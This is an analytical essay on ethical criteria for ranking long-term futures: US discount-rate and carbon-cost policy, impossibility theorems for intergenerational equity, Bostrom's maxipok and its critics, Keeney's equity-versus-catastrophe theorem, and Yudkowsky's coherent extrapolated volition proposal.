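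In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees regulation, lowered the discount rate to 2%, as the Sabin Center reported in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The revised circular set default rates that fell gradually for distant effects. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell lists rates of 2.0% for effects up to 2079 and 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. Experts in economics and philosophy widely supported the 2% rate, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The government's official figure for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $190.

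President Trump reversed both policies in 2025. His January order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, so the discount rates for regulation are 3% and 7% again. The rates OMB published in March 2026 for leases and cost-effectiveness studies do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026). No official carbon cost remains. In *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, Chemnick (2025) reported that new guidance had revoked the $190 figure. That guidance was *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, in which Clark (2025) told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly requires it. He expected such cases to be "few to none", and the 2003 circular governs any that arise.

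Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the estimates were too uncertain and would mislead the public. He listed eight uncertainties, most of them about prediction or measurement, such as future population and economic growth. The last is which discount rate to use. Better data would reduce the other uncertainties, but much of the uncertainty about the discount rate would remain because the choice depends on how much weight future people should get.

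Published estimates vary widely, as Clark said, but an agency could give a range. Leaving the damage out of the sum has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, which is far below even Nordhaus's figure. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped create the carbon cost, told the reporter Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. That is unfair in one respect, since the $190 figure also depended on a value premise about δ, though readers could find that premise and dispute it.

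The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has followed the new approach. Harvard EELP (2026), a Harvard law school programme, notes that in an April 2026 rule on oil and gas facilities, the agency did not quantify the changes in emissions or benefits and reported only the savings, $2.5 billion over 15 years. When the EPA ended greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it projected savings of $1.3 trillion by 2055. Mother Jones' *Trump claimed his big EPA climate rollback will save Americans money* (2026) reports that the agency's own analysis also contained about $1.5 trillion in extra costs, mostly for fuel, repairs, insurance and congestion. The savings exceeded the costs only in a scenario with very low fuel prices. Neither total includes climate damage.

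### Two axioms for ranking futures

Economists can argue about δ indefinitely, so welfare theorists tried a different approach. They wrote down axioms that any fair ranking of futures should meet, and asked which rankings meet them. They describe a future as an endless list of numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), in which x₁ is the welfare of the first generation, x₂ that of the second, and so on. The list is endless because nobody can name the last generation. Two axioms look especially hard to reject:

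- Finite anonymity: if two generations swap their levels of welfare, the future is exactly as good as before.
- Pareto: if at least one generation gains and no generation loses, the future is better.

Finite anonymity puts Stern's value premise in mathematical form. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated the idea when he wrote that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of their happiness. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) quotes Ramsey's view that preferring earlier generations came "merely from the weakness of the imagination". The axiom requires impartiality between generations but no preference for equality. Suppose several futures differ only in the welfare of the first two generations. The axiom requires a future that begins (10, 0) to tie with one that begins (0, 10), but it does not require either to rank below one that begins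 (5, 5).

Neither of the obvious formulas satisfies both Pareto and anonymity. Adding up every generation's welfare gives infinity for both (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 1, 1, …), so the two rank equally, although Pareto requires the second to rank higher. Discounting keeps these sums finite but ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), which violates anonymity.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking can compare all futures consistently and satisfy anonymity, Pareto and continuity together. Continuity means that if one future is strictly better than another, it stays better after a small enough change to every generation's welfare. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans had shown that a few reasonable-looking conditions, including continuity, imply that a ranking must favour getting good things sooner.

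*On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation* (Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues, 2006) gives a related proof that replaces anonymity with a mild preference for equality, the assumption that sharing welfare evenly among some generations, with the total unchanged, never makes a future worse. In the future (1, ½, ¼, ⅛, …), every generation is above zero, so this future is better than one in which everybody has zero. By continuity, it is also better than any future close enough to zero for everybody. If the first 1,000 generations share their welfare equally, each gets less than 0.002, because their total is less than 2, and every later generation already had less than that. Sharing among more generations brings everybody as close to zero as we like. Once enough generations share, continuity makes the original future strictly better than the equalized one, which contradicts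 the assumption that sharing never makes a future worse.

Hara and colleagues did not assume that the ranking could compare every pair of futures, or that its comparisons were consistent with one another, so there are few ways to avoid their result. Continuity is probably the easiest condition to give up, since it only prevents sudden jumps in the ranking.

### Why no score can satisfy both axioms

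Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no social welfare function that assigns a real number to each endless future can satisfy both finite anonymity and Pareto, even if continuity is given up. The proof needs only two levels of welfare, a good life (1) and a bad life (0), so measuring welfare more crudely doesn't avoid the conflict.

1. Label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. This is possible because mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list.
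2. Pick any cut-off point r between 0 and 1. In future A(r), the generations with labels below r have good lives and all the others have bad ones.
3. Future B(r) is the same, except that the earliest generation with a bad life gets a good one. By Pareto, B(r) scores higher than A(r), so there is a gap between their scores on the number line.
4. Pick a higher cut-off, s. Infinitely many generations have labels between r and s, and they have good lives in A(s) but not in A(r). If the extra good life in B(r) went to a generation that has a bad life in A(s), swap it with a generation labelled between r and s. By anonymity, the score of B(r) stays the same. Everyone with a good life in B(r) now has one in A(s) as well, and A(s) contains more of them, so A(s) scores higher than B(r).
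5. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Every cut-off point has a gap of its own, and no two gaps overlap.
6. Each gap contains at least one fraction. But there are more points between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century, so there are not enough fractions to go round. The supposed score cannot exist.

A program like DICE looks for the highest value of one number, given by its objective function. If that function covers every possible endless future, it must either give some generations less weight or fail to count some improvements. This is a serious obstacle, and a faster computer or a better climate model would not remove it.

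### A ranking that exists but that nobody can write down

A ranking does not have to use numbers, just as someone can put novels in order of merit without scoring them. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking of futures exists that satisfies both axioms.

In Zame's sketch of the proof, Svensson starts with the comparisons that the axioms together settle. Future y is better than future x if, after reordering finitely many generations in y, nobody does worse than in x and somebody does better. This leaves many pairs undecided, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Svensson then uses a theorem that any consistent partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. That theorem relies on the Axiom of Choice, the mathematical assumption that one can pick an item from every set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. The proof shows that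 the missing comparisons exist but gives no way to find any of them.

Zame showed that no proof could avoid this. Suppose we create two futures by tossing a coin to decide whether each generation has a good or a bad life. Reordering a few generations cannot change which future ranks higher, so by a law of probability theory, the probability that the first ranks higher is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second has the same probability of ranking higher, and they can't both be certain to do so. Both probabilities are therefore 0, and in a complete ranking nearly all futures must tie.

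But turning over the first generation's coin changes each future into another, equally likely one, which by Pareto is strictly better or strictly worse. If nearly all futures tie, nearly all of them must also tie with their changed versions, which is a contradiction. A complete ranking that satisfies both axioms avoids this contradiction because the probabilities used in the argument do not exist for it. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-measurable.

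From this Zame showed that the existence of such a ranking cannot be proved or disproved from the axioms behind almost all formal economics. Even with the Axiom of Choice, no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to meet the requirements. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, used different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that any ranking satisfying both axioms either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or has no explicit description. A computer program is an explicit description, so nobody can write a program that ranks every endless future and prove that it treats generations impartially and counts every improvement.

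The theorems cover every conceivable endless future, including highly irregular ones. If we consider only futures that eventually repeat a pattern, an explicit rule works. It keeps a running total of the difference between two futures and ranks the first higher if the total's long-run average is positive. For (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and averages ½, so the first future ranks higher. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it favours moving every good life one generation earlier, so it still gives some preference to the present.

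### Ways out and their costs

Choosing a usable criterion means giving something up. The table compares five rules on three futures. In A, the first three generations live very well (welfare of 10) and every later one lives badly (2). In B, every generation has a welfare of 7. In C, the first generation makes a sacrifice and has 5, and every later generation has 8.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best | What the rule gives up |
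|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, with weights ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 9 | 7 | 6.5 | A | Anonymity |
| Maximin (the worst-off generation's level) | 2 | 7 | 5 | B | Pareto |
| Overtaking (who stays ahead in the running total) | – | – | – | C | A complete ranking |
| Total over three generations | 30 | 21 | 21 | A | Everyone after the third generation |
| Chichilnisky's criterion, with θ = 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 7.25 | C | Anonymity |

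Discounting is appealing largely because it always gives an answer. Its drawback is that harms count for less the further in the future they occur. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, one death today counts as much as about 1,700 equally bad deaths 500 years from now.

Maximin ranks futures by the welfare of their worst-off generation. It protects every generation from being sacrificed for the others, but it treats welfare levels of (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 5, 5, …) across successive generations as equally good, and it would stop a poor first generation from saving anything for richer descendants. Rawls, whose theory of justice is associated with maximin, saw this problem and proposed a separate principle for saving between generations.

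Under the overtaking rule, one future is better than another if its running total eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead by some minimum margin. C's total passes B's in the fourth generation. The rule satisfies anonymity and Pareto, but Zame proved that every explicit rule that satisfies anonymity leaves almost all pairs of random futures unranked. Real policies are not random, and many of them will be comparable. But the rule can give harsh answers. It approves a policy that takes 1 unit from the first generation and gives 0.001 to each later one, because the gains outweigh the loss after 1,000 generations.

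With a finite horizon, a plain total satisfies both axioms for everyone within it, but the planner must justify ignoring people born just after it ends. Stern's approach avoids a fixed end date by assuming a constant yearly chance of extinction, which makes the expected total finite while treating everyone who does live equally. This works only if the risk persists. If the yearly risk began at 0.1% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of never dying out, and the expected total would again be infinite.

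Graciela Chichilnisky, a mathematician and economist who had worked on the Bariloche model, proposed a compromise in the 1990s. She wanted a rule under which neither the present nor the distant future could dictate the result. In its simplest form, her criterion is:

W = θ × (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + …) + (1 − θ) × (the level that welfare approaches in the long run)

The weights λ are positive and add up to 1, like the discounting weights in the table, and θ lies between 0 and 1. The first part is ordinary discounting. The second depends only on the level welfare approaches in the long run, so changing the welfare of any finite number of generations does not affect it. Chichilnisky's axioms do not fix θ, but its value affects which future the criterion selects. It selects future C when θ is 0.5, B when θ is 0.7, and A when θ is 0.8.

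Her criterion can also reward repeated delay. Suppose each generation has a welfare of 5 while the environment is damaged. The generation that repairs it has 0, and all later generations have 7. With θ at 0.5 and the weights in the table, the score is 5.25 if the first generation does the repair. Each postponement by one generation raises the score, which approaches 6 but never reaches it. If nobody ever does the repair, the score is only 5. There is therefore no best plan for a program to find. If welfare fluctuates forever without approaching any level, the planner also needs another rule for the second part of the criterion.

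### What AI proofs can settle

AI systems can now prove major theorems in a form that can be verified by a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Researchers could use these systems to test hundreds of combinations of conditions, find which are compatible, and identify the weakest assumption that causes each conflict, as Hara and colleagues did by hand for a few cases. This would be useful partly because it could reveal that a government's official criterion breaks a condition the government claims to respect.

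The Basu-Mitra theorem establishes only that impartiality between generations, sensitivity to every improvement, and a numerical score for every endless future cannot all hold together. A finance ministry that needs a number may drop impartiality, while a philosopher who considers impartiality essential to ethics may drop the score and accept that some futures are not comparable. Both can accept the whole proof, so checking it again would not reduce their disagreement.

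An AI system could influence the ministry's and the philosopher's choices by working out consequences they had overlooked. The ministry might reconsider after learning that its discount rate counts one death now as equal to 1,700 deaths 500 years from now, and the philosopher might do so after seeing how much the overtaking rule can require of the poor. But somebody has to decide which of these results is harder to accept. A proof checker can't settle this, because it would accept correct derivations of both a high carbon price from Stern's δ and a low one from Nordhaus's. If a language model decides, its own habits of discounting may affect the answer.

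## Putting survival first, and where it conflicts with equity

Planners who disagree about discount rates may look for a goal that nobody could reasonably reject, and survival is the usual candidate. People have to be alive to pursue justice, knowledge or happiness, and a society that hasn't decided what it wants still has a reason to survive until it does. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a country can repeal a bad law or overthrow a tyrant. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, opens with Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents all future lives.

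Biologists can make a similar case without mentioning morality. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) treats a species' persistence as a precondition for any other kind of success. By that measure, humans have done poorly so far. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted around three billion. But Klotz separates survival value from moral value. Few people would exchange human society for bacteria that were likely to last longer, so most of us seem to want survival largely for what it makes possible.

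### What the argument supports

If survival matters because other goals depend on it, it is an instrumental goal and doesn't automatically come first. People need food to do anything else, but they don't spend all their time reducing the risk of starvation. How much safety to pursue depends on what a little more of it adds to the other goals and what it takes from them. Someone can also value humanity's continuation for its own sake. That is a respectable final goal, but it is then one value premise among several, and the fact that other goals depend on survival no longer gives it priority.

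The permanence of extinction is a good reason for caution, but the death of a child who starves because the government spent its money on asteroid defence is also permanent.

The argument also leaves open what has to survive. If it is the species, a few thousand people in bunkers would be enough, and so would a future in which AI systems ran the world and kept some humans as a protected species. If it is civilisation, the goal is closer to the 1972 criterion of avoiding collapse, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship could meet it. A third answer is the ability to choose, which fits the argument best because the point of surviving was to let people pursue their goals and discover better ones. It is also the hardest to measure, and people who disagree about political freedom will disagree about whether it has survived.

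### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Nick Bostrom introduced the best-known survival-first criterion, maxipok, in 2002 and restated it in 2013. Maxipok is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so the rule also covers a permanent global dictatorship or a future in which humans are kept as if in a zoo. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb for people trying to do good impartially.

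His reason was the number of people who might live in the future. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be ten million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Maxipok does badly in an example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that works on the long-term future. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also permanently reduce diversity and freedom, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Forethought divides the effect of any such policy into two parts:

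gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 means without the policy, and 1 means with it. If K₀ is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to expected value by improving the odds of survival and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 by making the future worse, a net loss of 4. Someone who follows maxipok counts only the gain from survival, and so chooses the world government.

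### One percentage point, and who pays for it

Maxipok also leaves out who bears a policy's costs. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction this century, and a ten-year safety programme costing $300 billion a year could raise that chance to 91%. A government could pay for the programme in two ways.

- **A levy on the poor** takes $300 a year from each of the poorest billion people, who live on $900 a year. It causes 20 million early deaths from hunger and disease.
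- **A levy on the rich** takes $300 a year from each of the richest billion, who live on $45,000. It causes no deaths, but the money arrives a little later, so the chance of survival rises to 90.99% instead of 91%.

Maxipok selects the levy on the poor because 91% is more than 90.99%. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, as Stern assumed, the poor lose about 60 times as much welfare as the rich would have lost. Under maxipok, neither that loss nor the 20 million deaths count. If we count only people now alive, the extra hundredth of a percentage point prevents 800,000 expected deaths (0.0001 × 8 billion), far fewer than the 20 million, so the levy on the rich is clearly better. But if we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the same increase in probability saves a trillion expected lives, 125 times the world's present population, so almost no sacrifice by people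 now living could outweigh it.

The simplest defence of maxipok is that it is only a rule of thumb, which nobody should apply to a case like this. That is reasonable, but a planner then needs another criterion for when to stop using the rule, and must settle the hard cases by that criterion. Defenders can also say that maxipok covers only the impartial good, and that people's rights limit how anyone may pursue it. Such limits would rule out the levy on the poor, but accepting them means that survival no longer always comes first.

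In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley accept that the argument from future lives "overshoots", and that democratic governments can't base policy on it because it would justify extreme costs to the present generation. They argue that governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The levy on the rich, for example, costs $3 trillion and prevents about 79 million expected deaths among people now alive. That is roughly $38,000 per death prevented, which is very cheap by the standards of safety regulation in rich countries. This seems to me the best defence of spending heavily on survival, and it treats survival as one benefit to weigh against others.

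### The quality of the future

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks concentrating on survival neglects a larger opportunity. He multiplies the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century by how good the future will be if it does, as a percentage of the best people could feasibly achieve. To illustrate, he sets the chance at 80% and the percentage at 10%, which are close to his own views.

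Removing all the risk would then raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but a surviving future would have only a tenth of its possible value, so the gain would be 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 90%), which is 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating every existential risk. MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably badly run, so the futures that safety work saves may be worse than average.

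The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If surviving futures would on average reach 90% of what is possible, removing the risk would gain 18% and perfecting those futures only 8%, so survival would matter more. MacAskill's low figure reflects his view that a society free of today's obvious problems could still fall far short of the best possible one. Someone who thinks that peace, freedom and plenty for everyone would be nearly as good as the best possible future should reject the 10%. No forecast could show which of them is right.

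MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that the long-term future is hard to improve, so he claims only that trying to improve it is in the same range of importance as working on survival. He also thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision of the ideal society. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still steer towards the best outcomes, which comes close to treating society's ability to choose as the thing to preserve.

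Maxipok would be safe to follow if every future were either excellent or nearly worthless. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into these two groups, and he suggested that many good enough civilisations would tend towards the best course. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator could produce almost any kind of society, and might learn what is right without caring about it. Different groups might also divide the resources of space among themselves, and some would use their share far better than others.

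Another defence of maxipok is that survival is the only thing we can affect for long, because the effects of today's laws and values will fade. Forethought answers that this century could settle some matters more or less for good, such as the powers of a world government or the legal rights of digital beings. Both sides are guessing about events without precedent, but maxipok depends on a stronger assumption, that nearly all the middling futures are either very unlikely or beyond our influence.

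### How large are the stakes?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges survival-first reasoning without disputing its ethics. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r) ÷ r, which is only four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century, but 999 at 0.1%.

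Suppose each century is worth v and carries a risk r that humanity does not survive it. Surviving this century secures its value plus the expected value of later ones, v ÷ r in total. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the cut is worth f × v because r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century, because the risk in the next century remains. A programme that cut this century's risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

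Reducing extinction risk is worth more if later centuries are better than the present one, but it is still worth less when the risk is high. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 centuries like the present one when the risk is 2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. So in this model, people who think extinction is very likely have less to gain from preventing it, though they often argue hardest for doing so.

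Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point refers to humanity's chance of surviving for a billion years. To have even that small a chance, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century, whereas many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

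Thorstad also re-examined an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes could save a year of life for $18 to $50. That estimate used one of their three methods for calculating the danger and left out all the other ways humanity might die out. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the danger only in this century, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1%, the figures are much lower, so the result is quite sensitive to an assumption that the original estimate didn't state.

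The usual answer is that risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be living through what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which it will be much safer. *High risk, low reward* accepts that this would make the stakes enormous again, but finds little evidence for it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that some dangers arise only once. If people survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, for example, that risk may not return every century. The reply also notes that the extinction term in Stern's discount rate, 0.1% a year, would give humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, which seems far too gloomy if we aren't certain the rate is constant.

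The two levies show how much this dispute matters. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by the extra hundredth of a percentage point, for comparison with the 20 million deaths from the levy on the poor. Every row except the last assumes eight billion lives per century.

| Assumption | Lives saved | Better levy |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 0.8 million | On the rich |
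| Risk is 10% in every century | 8 million | On the rich |
| Risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one | 8 billion | On the poor |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | 1 trillion | On the poor |

A planner who isn't sure whether risk will fall can average the middle two rows. The levy on the poor then does better if the chance of a fall to 0.01% is above about 0.15%. The reply to Thorstad puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that the figure was just a subjective judgement.

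### False precision and the illusion of neutrality

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object to this kind of number. They use the term "false precision" for putting experts' guesses about unprecedented events into formulas that work best with observed frequencies, such as the results of coin tosses. Multiplying a guess by a nearly infinite number of future people produces a number so large that no present concern can outweigh it.

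Loi and colleagues also describe an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a ranking based on it can seem neutral. But dignity and rights get little weight in the ranking, however important they are, because they are hard to put into the formula. Loi and colleagues suspect that planners overlook slower dangers too. Violations of human rights may weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats. If so, the levy on the poor could reduce the chance of survival as well as being unjust. They acknowledge that establishing whether forecasters neglect such dangers would take empirical research.

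Defenders can answer the complaint about guessing by saying that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and that an explicit guess is easier to criticise than a hidden one. This is a fair answer only if the planner publishes the range of estimates and shows where the decision changes, as it did above at 0.15%. MacAskill answers the complaint about rights by saying that people don't always have to maximise the good by whatever means, and that they also have duties to people alive today.

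Loi and colleagues go too far when they say that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their quantitative method, since Thorstad used that method to argue that global health may be the better investment. Their objection that the method only appears neutral is harder to answer. People can agree that extinction is terrible and still disagree about how much hunger a government may cause to make it slightly less likely, so a calculation based on that agreement still depends on a contested judgement about how much hunger is acceptable.

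### Keeney's theorem

In those examples, the conflict came from adding future lives to one side. In his 1980 paper *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney found a conflict that remains even when two policies cause the same expected number of deaths and no future people are involved. It is between catastrophe aversion, the wish to avoid very many deaths at once, and risk equity, a preference for making people's chances of dying more equal. Under risk equity, moving some risk from one person to another who faces less is an improvement, as long as the second person doesn't end up with the higher risk.

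A society of two people, Ann and Ben, faces two options. Option A kills Ann for certain and spares Ben. Option B gives each of them an independent 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one under both options. Someone who wants equity in who bears the risk will prefer B, because A places all of it on Ann. But B carries a 25% chance that both die, which would mean extinction, so someone averse to catastrophes will prefer A.

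When two people face independent risks of death, the chance that both die is one risk multiplied by the other. That chance is 9% when the risks are 90% and 10%, 21% when they are 70% and 30%, and 25% when both are 50%. The expected number of deaths is one in every case, but the worst outcome, in which both die, becomes more likely as the risks become more equal.

Keeney supposed that a planner gives each number of deaths d a utility u(d), a score that is higher for better outcomes, and picks the option with the highest expected score. Option A scores u(1). Option B scores ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2). Subtracting ½u(1) from both and multiplying by four shows that the planner prefers B exactly when

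u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1), or equivalently u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2).

The left side of the second inequality is the harm done by the first death, and the right side is the extra harm done by the second. Preferring B therefore means treating the second death as less bad than the first, which requires a convex curve, one that falls steeply at first and then flattens. Preferring A requires a concave curve, one that falls faster as deaths increase, so no single curve can support both preferences.

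| Utility | Shape | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −√d | Convex | −1 | −0.85 | B |
| −d | Straight | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| −d² | Concave | −1 | −1.5 | A |

The straight line corresponds to counting expected deaths, a common official measure that, as Keeney pointed out, takes no account of equity. But on a large scale, the convex curve leads to choices that hardly anyone who cares about sharing risks fairly wants. A planner who used −√d for all eight billion people would prefer a coin toss between nobody dying and everybody dying to the certain death of half of humanity.

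The philosopher John Broome concluded in *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982) that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that Keeney's inference about attitudes to risk was invalid. In the example, a score based only on the number of deaths contains no information about who was in danger, so it cannot reflect that option A is unfair to Ann. Keeney's arithmetic correctly shows that independent risks become more catastrophic as they become more equal. But a planner can value fairness directly without treating the second death as less important than the first.

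### What people prefer

A 1982 follow-up, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared two prospects for a group of N people. In one, exactly one person would die, but nobody knew who. In the other, each person had an independent one-in-N risk of dying. The results suggested that most people were averse to catastrophes and preferred the certain single death.

This is weaker evidence against equity than it seems. If the unknown victim is equally likely to be anyone, everyone faces a one-in-N risk in both prospects, so the respondents gave up no fairness by choosing the certain death. To test whether they would sacrifice equity, the survey would have needed to name the victim, as option A does.

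People's views also seem to change when money is involved. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) cites later studies suggesting that the public doesn't support spending more per life to prevent catastrophes than to prevent scattered deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't distinguish between the two either. The paper shows that a social welfare function can do so if the planner chooses a concave curve and applies it to the total welfare in each possible outcome before averaging.

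### When one person's risk depends on another's

Keeney's proof assumes that risks are independent, which they rarely are in a flood, an epidemic or a war. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) considers dependent risks and shows that, for two people with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation between those risks always means a more catastrophic distribution of deaths.

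Ann and Ben could toss one fair coin, with Ann dying on heads and Ben on tails. Each then has a 50% risk, as in option B, but exactly one of them dies, as in option A. Or the coin could decide for both together, so that both die on heads and both live on tails.

| Option | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ann dies | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
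| B: independent risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin picks the victim | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One coin for a shared fate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The coin that picks one victim is fairer than option A and no more catastrophic, so the conflict, which depended on the two risks being independent, disappears. Bernard and colleagues give a formula for the critical correlation above which equalising two risks makes the deaths more catastrophic. Starting from A and equalising the risks completely, the critical value is −1, the lowest correlation possible, which is the correlation the victim-picking coin produces. Every other way of giving Ann and Ben equal risks is more catastrophic than A.

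Less extreme starting points leave room for improvement on both counts. In one of the paper's examples, two people face independent risks of 50% and 25%, so the probability that both die is 12.5%. A policy could equalise the risks at 37.5% each and ensure that the two never die together. But if the correlation stays the same or rises, equalising the risks always makes the deaths more catastrophic, as Keeney found. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a car navigation system that reduces the gap between good and bad drivers but contains a bug that could make every car crash on the same day.

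With more than two people, knowing the correlation between each pair of risks isn't enough. The paper constructs a case with three people in which no two risks are correlated, before or after the change, and equalising two of the risks still doesn't make the deaths more catastrophic by its definition. A planner would need to know how all the risks move together, which is hard to know for a new technology.

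Extinction is the largest-scale risk in which everyone lives or dies together. A 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies has the same expected deaths as the certain death of the 80 million people in one region. A planner who cared only about equal risks would choose the 1% chance of extinction, because everyone faces it equally, while a planner who put survival first would sacrifice the region. Drawing lots to decide which 80 million die would satisfy both planners in theory, but the dangers from floods and factories are tied to particular places and can't be assigned by lot. Many people would also deny that any government may hold such a lottery. Bernard and colleagues suggest that policy makers may have to fall back on multi-criteria analysis, in which they score each option separately for equity and for catastrophe and then decide how much each score should count.

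## Coherent extrapolated volition, or letting an AI work out what humanity would want

Even with multi-criteria analysis, somebody has to decide how much each score counts. People disagree about that partly because they are badly informed or have not thought about it for long, so an AI could try to predict what they would decide with better information and more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to first work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, and then act on the answer.

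### How the proposal works

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him the empty box would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew better.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everybody at once:

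1. The AI starts with every human being now alive and models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what each of them would want if they knew more and could think faster and better.
3. It allows for the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the wish, and leaves it out.
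4. It predicts what people would want after growing up further together, because they form their values in company and not alone in a padded cell.
5. It looks for wishes that many of these improved people share and few of them strongly oppose.
6. It acts on those wishes and leaves other matters open.

"Coherent" means that different people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls contradictions within one person's wishes "muddle", as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. He also wanted the AI to measure "spread", which is how unpredictable someone's improved wishes are, and "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person today. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the AI would not be taking a majority vote. He left the rule for combining wishes unfinished, with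 no formula for weighing these factors.

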